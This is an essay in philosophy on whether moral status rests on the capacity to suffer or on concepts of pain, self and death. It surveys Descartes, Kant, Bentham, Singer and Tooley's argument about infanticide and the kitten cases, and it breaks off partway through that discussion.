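# Does moral concern depend on the capacity to suffer or on understanding pain and death?

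## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Philosophers call a being a *moral patient* if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. A person is a moral patient, but a car is not, since someone who wrecks a car may wrong its owner but does not wrong the car. Many beings are harder to classify, and philosophers have long disagreed about how much a being must understand to count morally. Some hold that the capacity to suffer is enough. Others hold that a being counts, or counts fully, only if it has certain concepts, such as the concept of pain, of death, or of itself as lasting through time.

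Tooley (1972) uses the example of a newborn kitten in *Abortion and Infanticide*. Crushing the kitten's paw hurts it, yet it very probably has no concept of pain, of death, or of itself as a creature with a past and a future. Tooley thought it seriously wrong to torture the kitten for an hour but not seriously wrong to kill it. Many people would disagree with him about the killing, but his two judgments are coherent, because what makes it wrong to cause a being pain may differ from what makes it wrong to kill it. An argument about one of these wrongs therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

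### Suffering, sentience and consciousness

*Suffering*, in the broad sense, means being in a state that is bad for the one in it. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The bioethics chapter *Moral Status* counts bodily sensations such as nausea, emotions such as fear, and moods such as irritability among these experiences, and treats even a creature that can feel only pain as sentient.

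*Phenomenal consciousness* is broader than sentience. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, even if it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2020) considers whether insects or some future robots might be conscious without being sentient. Such beings would have experiences, but none that felt good or bad. It is an open question whether anything could then go well or badly for them.

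For mammals, kittens and cows included, DeGrazia calls the case for pain overwhelmingly strong. He looks for six kinds of evidence:

- nerve endings that respond to damage
- a suitable brain
- guarding of injured body parts
- learning to avoid what hurt before
- a bodily opioid system or a response to painkillers
- a readiness to put up with something noxious for the sake of, say, water

Mammals meet all six criteria, but none of them tests whether an animal can think of what it feels *as pain*. A rat that crosses an electrified floor to drink is apparently weighing the shock against its thirst, and it could do that without any general idea of pain. Someone who thinks pain matters morally only in a being that has the concept of pain can therefore accept all of this evidence without changing their view.

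### Three concept requirements

A *concept requirement* is a claim that a being must have a particular concept before a particular harm to it counts morally, or counts fully. The three main ones in the literature concern different harms.

The requirement that a being have a concept of pain comes in two versions. In the first, a being without the concept cannot feel pain. This is a claim about how minds work, and it draws on the common idea, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain*, that whoever feels pain knows they are in pain. If knowing this involves classifying the feeling as pain, a creature that cannot classify it that way cannot be in pain. Higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if its subject represents or can represent being in it, can lead to a similar result. In the second version, the being does feel pain, but the pain does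 not count morally. This is an ethical claim, so no discovery about the kitten's brain could settle it.

*The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes how a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain faced this problem when revising the standard medical definition of pain. The 1979 definition covered experiences "described in terms of" tissue damage, but newborns and animals cannot describe their experiences. The task force's early draft used "perceived as such damage" instead. Critics pointed out that this might exclude newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals, which the change was meant to include. The final version requires only an unpleasant experience that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles one that is. Its notes add that individuals learn the concept of pain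 through their life experiences, which suggests that pain normally comes before the concept. The revision shows that specialists can define pain without requiring a concept of pain, though a definition adopted for clinical use doesn't prove anything about newborn minds.

A *self-concept* is the idea of oneself as a single subject of experience that continues through time. Tooley claims that an organism has a serious right to life only if it has this idea and believes that it is itself such a subject. He applies this requirement only to killing, and allows that a newborn kitten may have a right not to be tortured. Someone can therefore accept the self-concept requirement and reject the requirement of a concept of pain, as Tooley does.

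The last requirement is a concept of death. Some philosophers hold that death is a misfortune only for a being that has such a concept, perhaps just a minimal one, which means understanding that a dead individual no longer does what living ones do and never will again. This is a claim about harm rather than rights. An illness can be a great misfortune even if nobody has violated a right, and a kitten's death might likewise be bad for the kitten even if it had no right to life.

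### Being needed, being enough, and counting more

A condition is *necessary* for being a moral patient if every moral patient meets it, and *sufficient* if everything that meets it is a moral patient. *Moral Status* defends the view that sentience is both. On the same account, personhood is sufficient but not necessary. A person in this sense is a being that understands itself as having something like a life story. Newborn humans are not persons by this definition, but they are surely moral patients.

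The chapter also makes an argument that does not rely on humans. Suppose someone beats a wild bird to death for no reason, where nobody will ever find out. The bird has no owner, and the act offends no onlooker. It still seems wrong, and the only good explanation is that it wrongs the bird. A bird is not a person, so personhood cannot be necessary for being wronged.

All three concept requirements are claims about what is necessary, which affects what counts as evidence for them. If chimpanzees turned out to have a self-concept and killing them were seriously wrong, that would fit Tooley's requirement but give it little support, since a self-concept could be sufficient for a right to life without being necessary. Challenges to the requirement come from cases of beings that lack the concept, which is why kittens and newborns are discussed so often.

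Whether a being counts morally is also a separate question from how much it counts. *Moral Status* gives equal weight to comparable interests, so a moderate pain in a cow matters as much as a moderate pain in a person. It nonetheless ranks saving a person's life well above saving the life of a simple animal, because the person has more at stake: friendships, projects, values to live by. It also gives persons rights against being sacrificed for a greater total benefit. Beings with some awareness of themselves over time have weaker rights of this kind, and sentient beings with no self-awareness have none. So even in a theory built on sentience, a being's concepts affect how much it can lose and how strongly it is protected from being sacrificed, though not whether it counts. The claim that the *same* pain matters more in a being that understands it goes further, and it conflicts with giving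 equal weight to comparable interests.

### What it is to have a concept

The three requirements have no definite meaning until we say what it means to have a concept. In this dispute, it means being able to think of something as a certain kind of thing, not merely react to it. Philosophers have not agreed on how to tell this kind of thinking from mere reaction. *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007) describes a literature with two extreme camps that share no criteria. One denies that animals have either concepts or beliefs, and the other holds that some animals have both.

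The easiest test to pass of whether an animal has a concept is reliable sorting. In a 1976 experiment by Herrnstein and colleagues, pigeons pecked differently at photographs depending on whether they contained a tree. They did so even when the photographs showed distant trees, parts of trees, or near misses such as a stick of celery. Many writers concluded that pigeons have the concept of a tree. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, disagreed, because recognising an X doesn't require recognising it *as* an X. They observed that a person can learn to pick distributors out of a pile of engine parts by their shape and still have no idea what a distributor is.

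Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, proposed a harder test, which credits an animal with a concept if it sorts things reliably, notices some of its own sorting errors, and sorts better as a result. Such an animal must have some internal standard to check its perceptions against. Allen offered the test as good evidence for a concept rather than as a definition. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, replied that it is a proposal about what to call a concept, and argued that it fits vervet monkeys, whose young sometimes give the wrong alarm call and improve with time. The disagreement matters because, if the test is only evidence, an animal that fails it may still have the concept.

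The strictest test is language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* sets out Donald Davidson's argument that a creature can believe something only if it has the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be wrong. He also held that only a creature with language can have that concept. On this view, animals have no beliefs or thoughts of any kind.

Whether an animal has a concept of death depends on what counts as having a concept. Harvester ants carry dead nestmates to the refuse pile. If sorting the dead from the living is enough, the ants have a concept of death. But they respond to chemicals from the decaying body, and will carry off a living nestmate that an experimenter has daubed with oleic acid. Allen and Hauser conclude that the ants can recognise dead ants without recognising that those ants are dead. People can revise what they treat as evidence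 of death. For example, since cardiopulmonary resuscitation was introduced, they no longer treat a missing pulse as conclusive.

The answer is less clear for monkeys. Allen and Hauser proposed playing the recorded distress call of a dead vervet infant to its mother from a hidden speaker. A mother who searched might think her infant was merely missing, while one who ignored the call within days of the death might have grasped that the infant was gone for good. Allen and Hauser admit that she might also not have heard it. Ants therefore pass the sorting test but fail a test that requires a representation independent of any one cue, which vervets might pass. Every animal without language fails Davidson's test, and so do human babies.

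It is hard to separate humans from other animals by requiring that they have concepts, because an easy test includes the animals the requirement was meant to exclude, and a strict one excludes young children. Richard Rorty, cited in Crary's *Dogs and Concepts* (2012), held that children acquire concepts at around the age of four. Crary argues for a notion of concepts flexible enough to fit some dogs.

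### The argument from marginal cases

The trouble with young children is one instance of a general form of argument. Its usual name is the *argument from marginal cases*, though the organisation Animal Ethics, in *The argument from species overlap*, prefers the name in its title. Let C be any intellectual capacity that someone proposes as the reason why humans count and animals do not, or not fully. The argument then runs:

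1. If a being lacks C, it is right to deny it full moral consideration.
2. Some humans lack C.
3. So it is right to deny those humans full moral consideration.

Most people reject the conclusion. The second premise is plainly true of capacities such as practical rationality, which newborns lack, so people who reject the conclusion must give up the first. Without the first premise, lacking C no longer justifies treating animals worse either. In *The Argument from Marginal Cases*, Tanner (2011) describes the resulting choice: either both these humans and animals are morally considerable, or neither are. These humans often include people with cognitive disabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that most philosophers who used them as test cases were not primarily concerned with how anyone treats them.

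One response is to accept the conclusion for a particular harm. Tooley does this for killing. He argues that newborn humans have no right to life, and adds that adult cats and dogs may have one. Another response is that membership of the human species matters in itself, so lacking C counts against a cow but not against a baby. *Moral Status* argues that this choice of kind is arbitrary, because each human is also a primate, a mammal and a vertebrate. The fact that humans characteristically develop reason, even if some individuals never do, does not explain why species is the kind that matters.

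The argument is a test of consistency, so it is only as strong as one's confidence about the human case. It works best against the requirement to have a concept of pain, because hardly anyone will say that a newborn's pain does not matter. It has less force against the self-concept requirement, at least with readers who are willing to accept Tooley's view.

### Five test cases

The table below shows whether each of five kinds of being has the capacity to suffer and each of the three concepts. Question marks indicate uncertain entries. The table uses "concept" in the middle sense, which requires more than the ability to sort things but does not require language.

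It is uncertain whether the cow has a self-concept, partly because the best-known test for one is unreliable. In the mirror test, a researcher marks an animal's forehead and watches whether the animal uses a mirror to investigate the mark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), dogs fail this test but pass a version that uses the smell of their own urine, while a small fish, the cleaner wrasse, passes when the mark looks like a parasite. Researchers also dispute whether passing shows awareness of one's mind or only of one's body, and neither would amount to an idea of oneself as continuing through time.

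For severe dementia, the answers depend on the person and how far the illness has gone. The thinker without feelings is an imagined being that reasons as well as any adult and never feels anything good or bad. It could learn about pain from what others told it, but if people learn the concept of pain by being hurt, it is doubtful that being told would give it the full concept.

| Case | Can suffer | Concept of pain | Self-concept | Concept of death |
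|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Newborn human | yes | no | no | no |
| Cow | yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Person with severe dementia | yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Thinker without feelings | no | ? | yes | yes |

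## 1637 to 1975: how suffering replaced reason as the test

### Descartes on thought and pain

Most European philosophers before René Descartes thought that animals could feel but not reason. Following Aristotle, they held that a plant's soul handles nutrition and growth, that an animal's soul can also sense and move, and that only a human soul can reason. Descartes rejected the idea that animals have souls. Hatfield, in *Animals* (2008), traces this to Descartes's attempt to explain everything in the material world, including animal behavior, by the shape, size and motion of particles.

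In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes argued on two grounds that animals have no reason at all. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but never show that they are thinking what they say. Bees build honeycombs with great skill, but that skill does not carry over to other tasks, whereas reason works in any situation.

Neither ground concerns pain. Descartes needed his theory of mind to get from "animals don't think" to "animals don't feel". In that theory, intellect is the one essential property of any mind, and sensation is a form of intellect. He wrote to Marin Mersenne, his chief correspondent, in 1640 that pain "exists only in the understanding" and that animals have only the outward movements that go with it in us. Hatfield suggests a further reason why Descartes denied that animals feel. Sensing involves representing things, and Descartes may have assumed that whatever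 can represent things can also form general concepts. If so, he held an early view similar to the claim that a being without the concept of pain cannot feel pain, which Peter Carruthers revived in another form in 1989.

Descartes argued against minds that feel but do not reason on the grounds that any mind is immaterial and therefore immortal, and he thought it unlikely that worms, gnats and caterpillars have immortal souls. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that minds are immaterial. Hatfield points out that even on Descartes's own terms, God might have created lesser minds with sensation and appetite but no intellect. Descartes would then have had to rely on the simplicity of his mechanical explanations, and the question would be whether such mechanisms could produce what animals do.

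Henry More, a Cambridge philosopher who otherwise admired Descartes, challenged his view of animals in letters translated into English in Cohen (1936), *Descartes and Henry More on the Beast-Machine*. More described a hungry dog that steals a morsel and slinks away as if it knew it had done wrong. He also made an argument from marginal cases in 1649, pointing out that babies do not talk for months, yet Descartes believed they had rational souls. Descartes replied that babies share the nature of adults, while animals never develop enough to show any sure sign of thought.

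Scholars disagree about whether Descartes denied that animals feel. Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, separated seven claims that readers had treated as one: that animals are machines, that they are automata, and that they lack thought, language, self-consciousness, consciousness and feeling. He argued that Descartes held the first five but not the last. Calling an animal a machine does not rule out feeling, since Descartes called the human body a machine too. On Cottingham's reading, the "thought" that animals lack is reflective awareness of their own states, and a dog could lack that and still be in pain. His best evidence is in two letters. In 1646 Descartes wrote that a magpie trained with treats to say good-day is expressing its hope of eating. In 1649 he told More that he did not deny animals sensation, so far as it depends on a bodily organ.

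Hatfield takes that last qualification to mean that animals have working sense organs, and takes the magpie's "hope" to be a bodily state that steers its behaviour. Descartes had already written in 1638 that animals behave like us without "any real feeling or emotion in them". Cottingham concedes that his reading clashes with Descartes's division of everything into thinking minds and extended matter, which leaves no place for a dog to feel hunger. He attributes the clash to fuzziness in Descartes's thinking about consciousness. The traditional reading fits more of the texts, especially the letter to Mersenne. By 1649, though, Descartes called his view only the most probable one, because the human mind cannot see into animals' hearts.

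In the 1649 letter, Descartes also told More that his opinion was less cruel to animals than kind to people, because it cleared them of any suspicion of crime when they killed or ate animals. Hatfield observes that this would be little comfort if the animals could feel. The remark also suggests that Descartes took feeling to be morally important. On the traditional reading, he denied that dogs feel pain; he did not say that their pain counts for nothing because they cannot reason.

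### Kant and indirect duties

Immanuel Kant accepted that animals feel pain but denied that we owe them anything for that reason. In his lectures on ethics, he said that animals are not self-conscious and exist "merely as the means to an end", the end being man (quoted in Sebo 2005, *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*). In the *Groundwork* (1785), he argued that rational nature is an end in itself, with a value that every rational being must respect. In his view, animals lack this value because they act only on inclination.

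Kant still thought it wrong to be cruel to animals. He saw our duties about animals as duties to human beings, because hurting an animal can harm a person who cares about it and can make the one who does it more violent towards people. Kant required self-consciousness for being wronged in any way, whereas Tooley would later require an idea of oneself for a right to life but not for a right against torture.

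Sebo replies that on this view, beheading a kitten is morally equivalent to beheading a teddy bear, since each is wrong only because of what it does to people. Kant can answer that cruelty to kittens does more harm to a person's character because a kitten's struggles resemble human ones, but this is a psychological prediction that could be false of a particular person. On Kant's view, someone who tortured a stray kitten in secret and became no harsher to people would have wronged nobody.

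Sebo also argues that the view gives the wrong results for humans. If only rational nature matters directly, then cutting off someone's arm is not directly wrong, because a person can reason perfectly well with one arm, but giving a patient an anaesthetic is, because it suspends reason. A Kantian can fairly reply that amputating someone's arm against their will overrides their choice, and so shows contempt for their reason without damaging it, while the patient has agreed to the anaesthetic. This reply does not help with newborns, who have made no choices to override. To explain why hurting a newborn wrongs the newborn, a Kantian seems to need something like Sebo's own conclusion that reason makes us capable of having duties, but those duties can protect wishes that need no reason, such as the wish not to be hurt. Some later Kantians have taken a similar view. *Medical Research on Animals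 and the Question of Moral Standing* argues from Kant's moral philosophy that painful or fatal experiments on animals are wrong.

### Bentham's footnote

The best-known statement of the opposing view is a footnote in Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789. Bentham was a founder of utilitarianism, the theory that right actions are those that produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The footnote is attached to a passage complaining that ancient jurists neglected the interests of animals and so reduced them to the class of things. Daily Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham on Animal Ethics* points out that Bentham was arguing there for legal protection, and that later admirers applied his words to ethics in general.

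Bentham begins by observing that Hindu and Muslim law had paid some attention to animals' interests. He then asks why laws everywhere had not given them as much attention as human interests, with "allowance made for the difference in point of sensibility". He answers that laws grew out of mutual fear, and animals had no means of making people afraid of them. He says no reason can be given why animals' interests *ought* not to have equal attention.

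Before Bentham asks whether animals can suffer, he defends eating them. He argues that if being eaten were all that happened to animals, there would be good reason to let people eat them, because "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse". Animals, he says, have none of our "long-protracted anticipations of future misery", and the death we give them is usually quicker and less painful than the one they would meet in nature. He adds that we may kill animals that "molest" us, since they are "never the worse for being dead".

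But Bentham sees no reason to let people torment animals, and several reasons to forbid it. He compares the legal position of animals with that of slaves, and notes that the French had already recognised that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor. He hopes people will one day see that the number of legs, hairy skin or a tail is no better a reason. He also rejects reason and speech as the dividing line, because a grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old baby. Even if that were not so, he adds, it would make no difference, because the question is not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but ..."

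That final step makes the argument stronger than a comparison of abilities, because Bentham holds that cleverness is irrelevant to whether torment is wrong. If the case for animals depended on horses being cleverer than babies, it would be weaker if babies turned out to be cleverer than they look.

Understanding does seem relevant to Bentham's view of killing. He says that being eaten does not harm animals, because they cannot look ahead and dread what is coming. So in the same note he rejects reason as a test for cruelty and uses a difference in understanding to excuse slaughter. He would presumably have agreed with Tooley that torturing a kitten is wrong but killing it quickly is permissible, although he did not rely on a theory of rights.

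Bentham's two reasons are also too weak to support his conclusion that animals are "never the worse" for being killed for food. Both concern suffering before or during death, so they show that a quick slaughter may cause an animal little pain, but not that the animal loses nothing. Bentham counted pleasure as a good, and a healthy young cow may have years of pleasure ahead of it. Comparing a quick death now with a slow one later leaves those years out. He needed a reason why lost pleasures do not count against a death, and the footnote does not give one.

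Bentham did not hold steadily to the footnote either. The philosopher John Passmore, in a passage quoted on the blog Animal Ethics (2008), says that Bentham's later writings moved back towards the older view. The *Traités*, which Étienne Dumont edited from Bentham's manuscripts, condemn cruelty to animals only because it can make people indifferent to human suffering, a reason close to Kant's. In the *Constitutional Code*, Bentham emphasized the intelligence of grown animals, which the footnote had set aside. Passmore did not know why Bentham changed his mind. The dissertation *Bentham on the Moral and Legal Status of Animals* finds half a dozen different arguments about animals across his works, and notes that he defended eating them, working them and even hunting them.

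Later utilitarians took up the bolder position. When the Cambridge philosopher William Whewell cited Bentham's concern for animals as an absurd consequence of utilitarianism, John Stuart Mill accepted the consequence. In the passage reprinted as *A Defense of Bentham*, Mill supposes that a practice causes animals more pain than it gives people pleasure. If people who had outgrown their selfishness did not agree that it was immoral, he wrote, the principle of utility should be condemned for ever.

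### Singer's equal consideration of interests

Peter Singer turned Bentham's question into a full argument in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Villanueva, in *Against Animal Liberation*, sets it out together with Singer's later restatements. It has five steps:

1. Humans differ in intelligence and in every other ability, so their equality cannot consist in being alike. It is a principle about how to treat people, which requires us to give like interests equal weight, whoever has them.
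2. The capacity for suffering and enjoyment is a prerequisite for having any interests. It is also sufficient, because whatever can suffer has at least an interest in not suffering.
3. Many animals can suffer, so they have interests.
4. Belonging to another species is no better a reason for discounting an interest than belonging to another race or sex. Singer calls such discounting *speciesism*, a word he took from Richard Ryder.
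5. So an animal's suffering matters as much as the like suffering of a human being.

In the last step, "like" refers to pains that match in intensity and duration. Singer holds that how bad a pain is depends on these two things, so two such pains are equally bad even if only one of the sufferers understands what is happening. This contradicts the view that pain counts less in a being without the concept of pain. It does not imply that a slap hurts a horse as much as it hurts a baby. Equal consideration does not require equal treatment either. For example, it does not require giving dogs the right to vote, because they have no interest in voting.

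Opponents mostly attacked the first and fourth steps by arguing that human equality does rest on an ability. Bonnie Steinbock (1978) held that a being needs some minimum of intelligence to have the moral worth that humans have. But some humans fall below any such minimum. Villanueva reports that Steinbock was horrified by the idea of experimenting on people with severe mental disabilities, even where she would accept the same experiments on animals, but admitted that her horror might not be a moral emotion. Joseph Margolis (1974) went further and allowed that one could consistently deny rights to infants as well as animals, though few people will accept denying rights to infants in order to exclude animals.

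The argument concerns like interests, and a cow and a person might not have the same interest in going on living, even if their pains are alike. It therefore doesn't imply that killing an animal is as bad as killing a person. Singer treats killing as a separate question and gives extra weight to the lives of beings that are aware of themselves as having a past and a future. Someone could accept all five steps and still think, as Bentham did, that a painless death does a cow no harm. Singer bases his argument for vegetarianism mainly on what farming does to animals while they are alive.

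### The sentience principle

In *Boundaries of Consideration* (2023), Godfrey-Smith examines the general principle behind Bentham's question and Singer's second step, which he states as the claim that all and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration. The claim that all sentient beings have such interests faces different objections from the claim that only sentient beings do.

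A principle that covers all sentient beings may cover far more animals than its defenders had in mind. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues found in 2022 that bumblebees avoid painfully hot feeders, but less so when those feeders give sweeter sugar water than the cool ones. The bees also relied on memory to make this trade-off, which suggests that they were weighing the heat against the reward. Snails that have had an electric shock become jumpy in general, not just towards whatever shocked them. If such animals feel anything bad, their interests count under the principle, and they far outnumber humans. Carruthers has said he takes it as a fixed point that invertebrates make no direct claims on us, even if they have minds. But our not wanting insects to count is poor evidence that they don't, and the principle leaves open how much they count.

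A harder problem is that sentience may have no sharp lower limit. Godfrey-Smith expects it to fade gradually through simpler nervous systems, in which case "all sentient beings" is not a definite group. Selim Berker suggested to him that being worthy of consideration can also come in degrees, so that the more clearly a being is sentient, the more worthy its interests are. This fits the biology, but it implies that if a newborn baby turned out to be less clearly sentient than an adult pig, the baby's interests would be less worthy than the pig's. Many people who like Bentham's question would object to that conclusion.

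Plants are the best challenge to the view that only beings with experiences deserve moral concern. In a 2019 experiment, evening primroses exposed to a recording of a flying bee made their nectar sweeter within three minutes, which probably improves their chances of cross-pollination. Godfrey-Smith thinks the plant is pursuing its own good by tracking its surroundings and responding to them, but he doubts that it feels anything. So something can be good for a being that has no experiences, and anyone who denies such beings moral concern has to explain why that good should not count.

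Bentham could easily justify limiting moral concern to sentient beings, because he thought that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for a being. The limit is harder to justify for philosophers who base ethics on agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own ends. Christine Korsgaard, in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), and Martha Nussbaum, in *Justice for Animals* (2023), take this approach but still limit their concern to sentient animals. Nussbaum contrasts a felt attraction to what seems good with merely mechanical movement. Godfrey-Smith replies that there is a third possibility, in which a primrose's response is directed at its good without being felt, and need not be mechanical in any sense that doesn't also apply to us.

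He nevertheless accepts something like the sentience principle. He says agency does not matter in beings that feel nothing, but matters a great deal in complex beings such as humans, and for more than the pleasure it brings. He admits that this position is not fully systematic and that nothing forces us to accept it. He defends it by arguing that respect for choice developed to govern dealings between people, and that plants are too far from that setting for it to apply much to them. He thinks we discover which beings are sentient but have to decide which ones to consider, and that more than one decision can be reasonable.

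## From 1972: the argument that desires require concepts

An argument about like interests leaves open whether a newborn has any interest in staying alive. Three years before *Animal Liberation*, Tooley had argued that a newborn has no right to life because it cannot want to go on living. He was writing about abortion, and thought its defenders had never explained why killing should become wrong at birth, and could not do so without asking what gives anyone a right to life. His answer depends on the claim that a being can desire only what it has the concepts to think about. In 1980 the American philosopher R. G. Frey used a stronger version of that claim to argue that animals desire nothing and so have no interests.

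### Tooley's premises

Tooley's argument runs as follows:

1. A has a right to X only if A is a subject of experiences and is capable of desiring X. If A does desire X, others have an obligation, which stronger reasons can override, not to deprive A of it.
2. So A has a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences only if A is capable of desiring to go on existing as one.
3. To desire something is to desire that a proposition be true. Nobody can desire that without understanding the proposition, and understanding it takes the concepts it contains.
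4. So a being can desire to go on existing as a subject of experiences only if it has the concept of such a subject and believes that it is one.
5. Newborn humans have neither the concept nor the belief.
6. So newborn humans have no serious right to life.

Tooley offers the first premise as a rough account of what it means to have a right. If a man asks you to smash his watch, you do not violate his right to the watch by smashing it. Tooley concludes from cases like this that the obligations attached to a right depend on what its holder wants. He mentions experiences to rule out machines, because he thinks a thing without consciousness cannot have rights, however it behaves. This excludes a robot that hunts for an electrical outlet, even if someone might describe it as wanting to recharge.

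Tooley uses the term "subject of experiences" in the second premise because he finds the phrase "right to life" misleading. He imagines a future technology that reprograms an adult's brain, replacing all the person's memories, beliefs, attitudes and personality traits. The organism survives, but he thinks we would say that the procedure had destroyed someone and violated that person's right to life. On his view, the right protects the continued existence of the subject of experiences.

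The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Tooley holds that "I want an apple" is shorthand for wanting it to be the case that I eat the apple in the next few minutes. On this account, wanting to stay alive is a desire about oneself as something that could continue or stop.

Tooley argues only that killing a newborn violates no right of the newborn's, and he allows that there could be other objections to it. He does not claim, as other philosophers soon did, that death is no misfortune for a being with no concept of it.

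### Why his premises separate torture from killing

Most adults would rather be tortured for an hour than killed, so killing an adult seems to be the worse wrong. Tooley judges that torturing a newborn kitten is worse than killing it, and he thinks most people agree. He counts it as a merit of his theory that it explains why the two cases differ.

By the third premise, a kitten with no concept of a self cannot desire that *it* should not suffer, because that thought contains a self. It can still desire that a particular sensation should stop, since that desire is only about the sensation. So by the first premise, the kitten can have a right not to be tortured. The desire to go on living cannot be rewritten without referring to a self, so by the same premise the kitten has no right to life.

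Other theories can also explain the reversal. Bentham distinguished tormenting animals from slaughtering them without using a theory of rights. Someone who thinks that a kitten's pain is as bad as ours, but that its life contains less of value, will also make the same two judgments. The kitten case therefore fits Tooley's requirement without giving much reason to prefer it to these rivals. It gives no such reason to readers who think that killing the kitten is seriously wrong.

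Tooley says that the kitten can want the sensation to stop so long as it has "the relevant phenomenal concepts", meaning concepts of kinds of feeling. If having a concept of pain takes more than reacting to pain, a newborn kitten very probably doesn't have one. On that standard, the kitten cannot want its pain to stop, so Tooley's premises give it no right against torture. A lower standard might credit the kitten with a concept of pain because it recoils from what hurts. But then a critic can ask why an animal that tells its own body from its surroundings shouldn't get credit for a simple concept of itself. Tooley can answer that a lasting subject of many experiences is far more complicated to think about than a present feeling. That is plausible, but the difference between torture and killing then depends on where he sets the standard for having a concept, which he does not say.

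### People who are asleep, disturbed or indoctrinated

The link between rights and desires, in its simplest form, leaves people with too few rights. Tooley gives three kinds of example. A patient in a temporary depression says he wishes he were dead, and his psychiatrist believes him and kills him. Someone is asleep or in a short coma and arguably desires nothing at that moment, so on this view a thief could take his car without violating his right to it. A man lets others sacrifice him to the gods because they have convinced him that he will be rewarded in another life, or a slave wants to be a slave because someone has conditioned him to want it.

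Tooley responds by widening the analysis so that others can violate a person's right to X if the person desires X, or would desire it now if not for emotional imbalance, temporary unconsciousness or conditioning. He admits he does not know exactly how to formulate the revision.

These exceptions might look arbitrary, because a newborn would also want to live if it were a few years older, yet immaturity is not on the list. Tooley answers that in all his examples the person still has the concepts that the desire requires. A woman who falls asleep keeps her idea of herself, just as she keeps her knowledge of French, whereas a newborn has no such idea. This difference is real, and it convincingly explains why sleep is an exception.

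Tooley's argument deals less well with indoctrination. He says that someone who would want not to be a slave if he had not been conditioned must still possess the concepts involved in that desire. Suppose a slaveholder indoctrinates a child so thoroughly that she never forms the idea of being free. By Tooley's rule she has no right to freedom, whereas a child whose conditioning was less complete does have one. More thorough indoctrination would therefore leave less to object to on the victim's behalf. One could avoid this result by counting what people would want if nobody had kept the concept from them. But that counts desires involving concepts the person has never had, and a defender of newborns will ask for the same allowance.

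Tooley later changed the theory. According to *Beyond infanticide*, a paper that attacks psychological accounts of the right to life, by 1988 he was basing rights on interests, which depend on a being's present and future desires. Sleepers then need no special exception, because they will have desires when they wake. One objection is that newborns will also have desires later. Tooley replied that no single person persists from infancy to adulthood, so the later desires do not belong to the newborn. The argument now depends on a disputed theory of personal identity, which anyone who believes they were once a baby will reject.

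### Do rights depend on desires?

A critic in 1997 accepted Tooley's evidence but analysed it differently. When a man asks you to smash his watch, you are released from your obligation because he has *expressed a desire* that you do it. The example does not show that you would be free to smash the watch if he merely had no desire to keep it. It therefore fits another principle equally well: unless A expresses a desire not to have X, others have an obligation not to deprive A of X. On this principle, a newborn's lack of a self-concept counts in favour of protecting it. A being that cannot conceive of its own continued life cannot give anyone permission to end it, so nothing can release us from whatever duty we have not to kill it.

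The rival principle needs no exception for sleepers, because a sleeper has not asked anyone to take his car. But it would need exceptions much like Tooley's for the depressed patient, who has said that he wants to die, and for the willing sacrifice. Taken alone, it would also give a newborn kitten a right to a university education, because the kitten has never declined one. To avoid this, the principle must apply only where we already have some duty to the being, and Tooley would ask where a duty not to kill a newborn comes from. The reply removes Tooley's argument that newborns cannot have a right to life, but it does not show that they have one.

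Tooley considered the counterexample of a young child who inherits an estate. The child may be unable to form the idea of owning an estate, yet most people would say that it is already hers. Tooley was inclined to say that she has no right to it until she is mature, and that nobody else has a right to it in the meantime. That protects the estate, but it gives an odd account of who is wronged when someone misuses it. If a guardian gambles the money away when the child is two, and she dies at three, he seems to have wronged her, but on Tooley's account the person wronged would be the mature owner, who never existed.

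*Beyond infanticide* makes the same point with more disturbing cases. If newborns have rights only to what they can desire, Tooley's account seems to permit much more than painless killing. It gives no reason, for the infant's own sake, against removing a healthy infant's organs for transplant or experimenting on one, provided the infant feels no pain. The paper looks for acts that even philosophers who accept infanticide will reject. Tooley regarded the usual horror at infanticide as a taboo rather than a reasoned prohibition, and he could say the same of these cases. He could also appeal to the effects on other people, as Kant did with cruelty to animals. But that reply has the same weakness as Kant's, since it explains the wrong by the effects on others rather than by what is done to the infant.

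### The injected kitten

Tooley tries to show that a newborn's potential to develop an idea of itself, which an ordinary kitten lacks, is irrelevant to whether it has a right to life. He imagines a chemical that, when injected into a kitten's brain, makes it grow into a cat that can think and talk as well as an adult human. Such a cat would have the same right to life as we do. But discovering the chemical would not oblige anyone to inject kittens, or make it seriously wrong to kill a kitten that had not been injected.

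Tooley then imagines that someone injects a kitten by accident. He argues that stopping the process, even by killing the kitten before it changes, is no worse than not starting it. The injected kitten has the same potential as a newborn baby, and he thinks it doesn't matter morally that the kitten acquired that potential later. So if it is not seriously wrong to kill the injected kitten, the baby's potential cannot be what makes it seriously wrong to kill the baby.

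Tooley's step from not starting the process to stopping it relies on what he calls the moral symmetry principle. It holds that intentionally stopping a process is morally the same as intentionally not starting it, if the motive is the same, both take little effort, and only the outcome of the process matters. To support the principle, he compares two cases in which Jones wants Smith dead. In the first, Jones shoots him. In the second, Jones sees that a bomb will kill Smith and doesn't warn him, glad that he won't have to kill Smith himself. Tooley finds no significant difference between the two.

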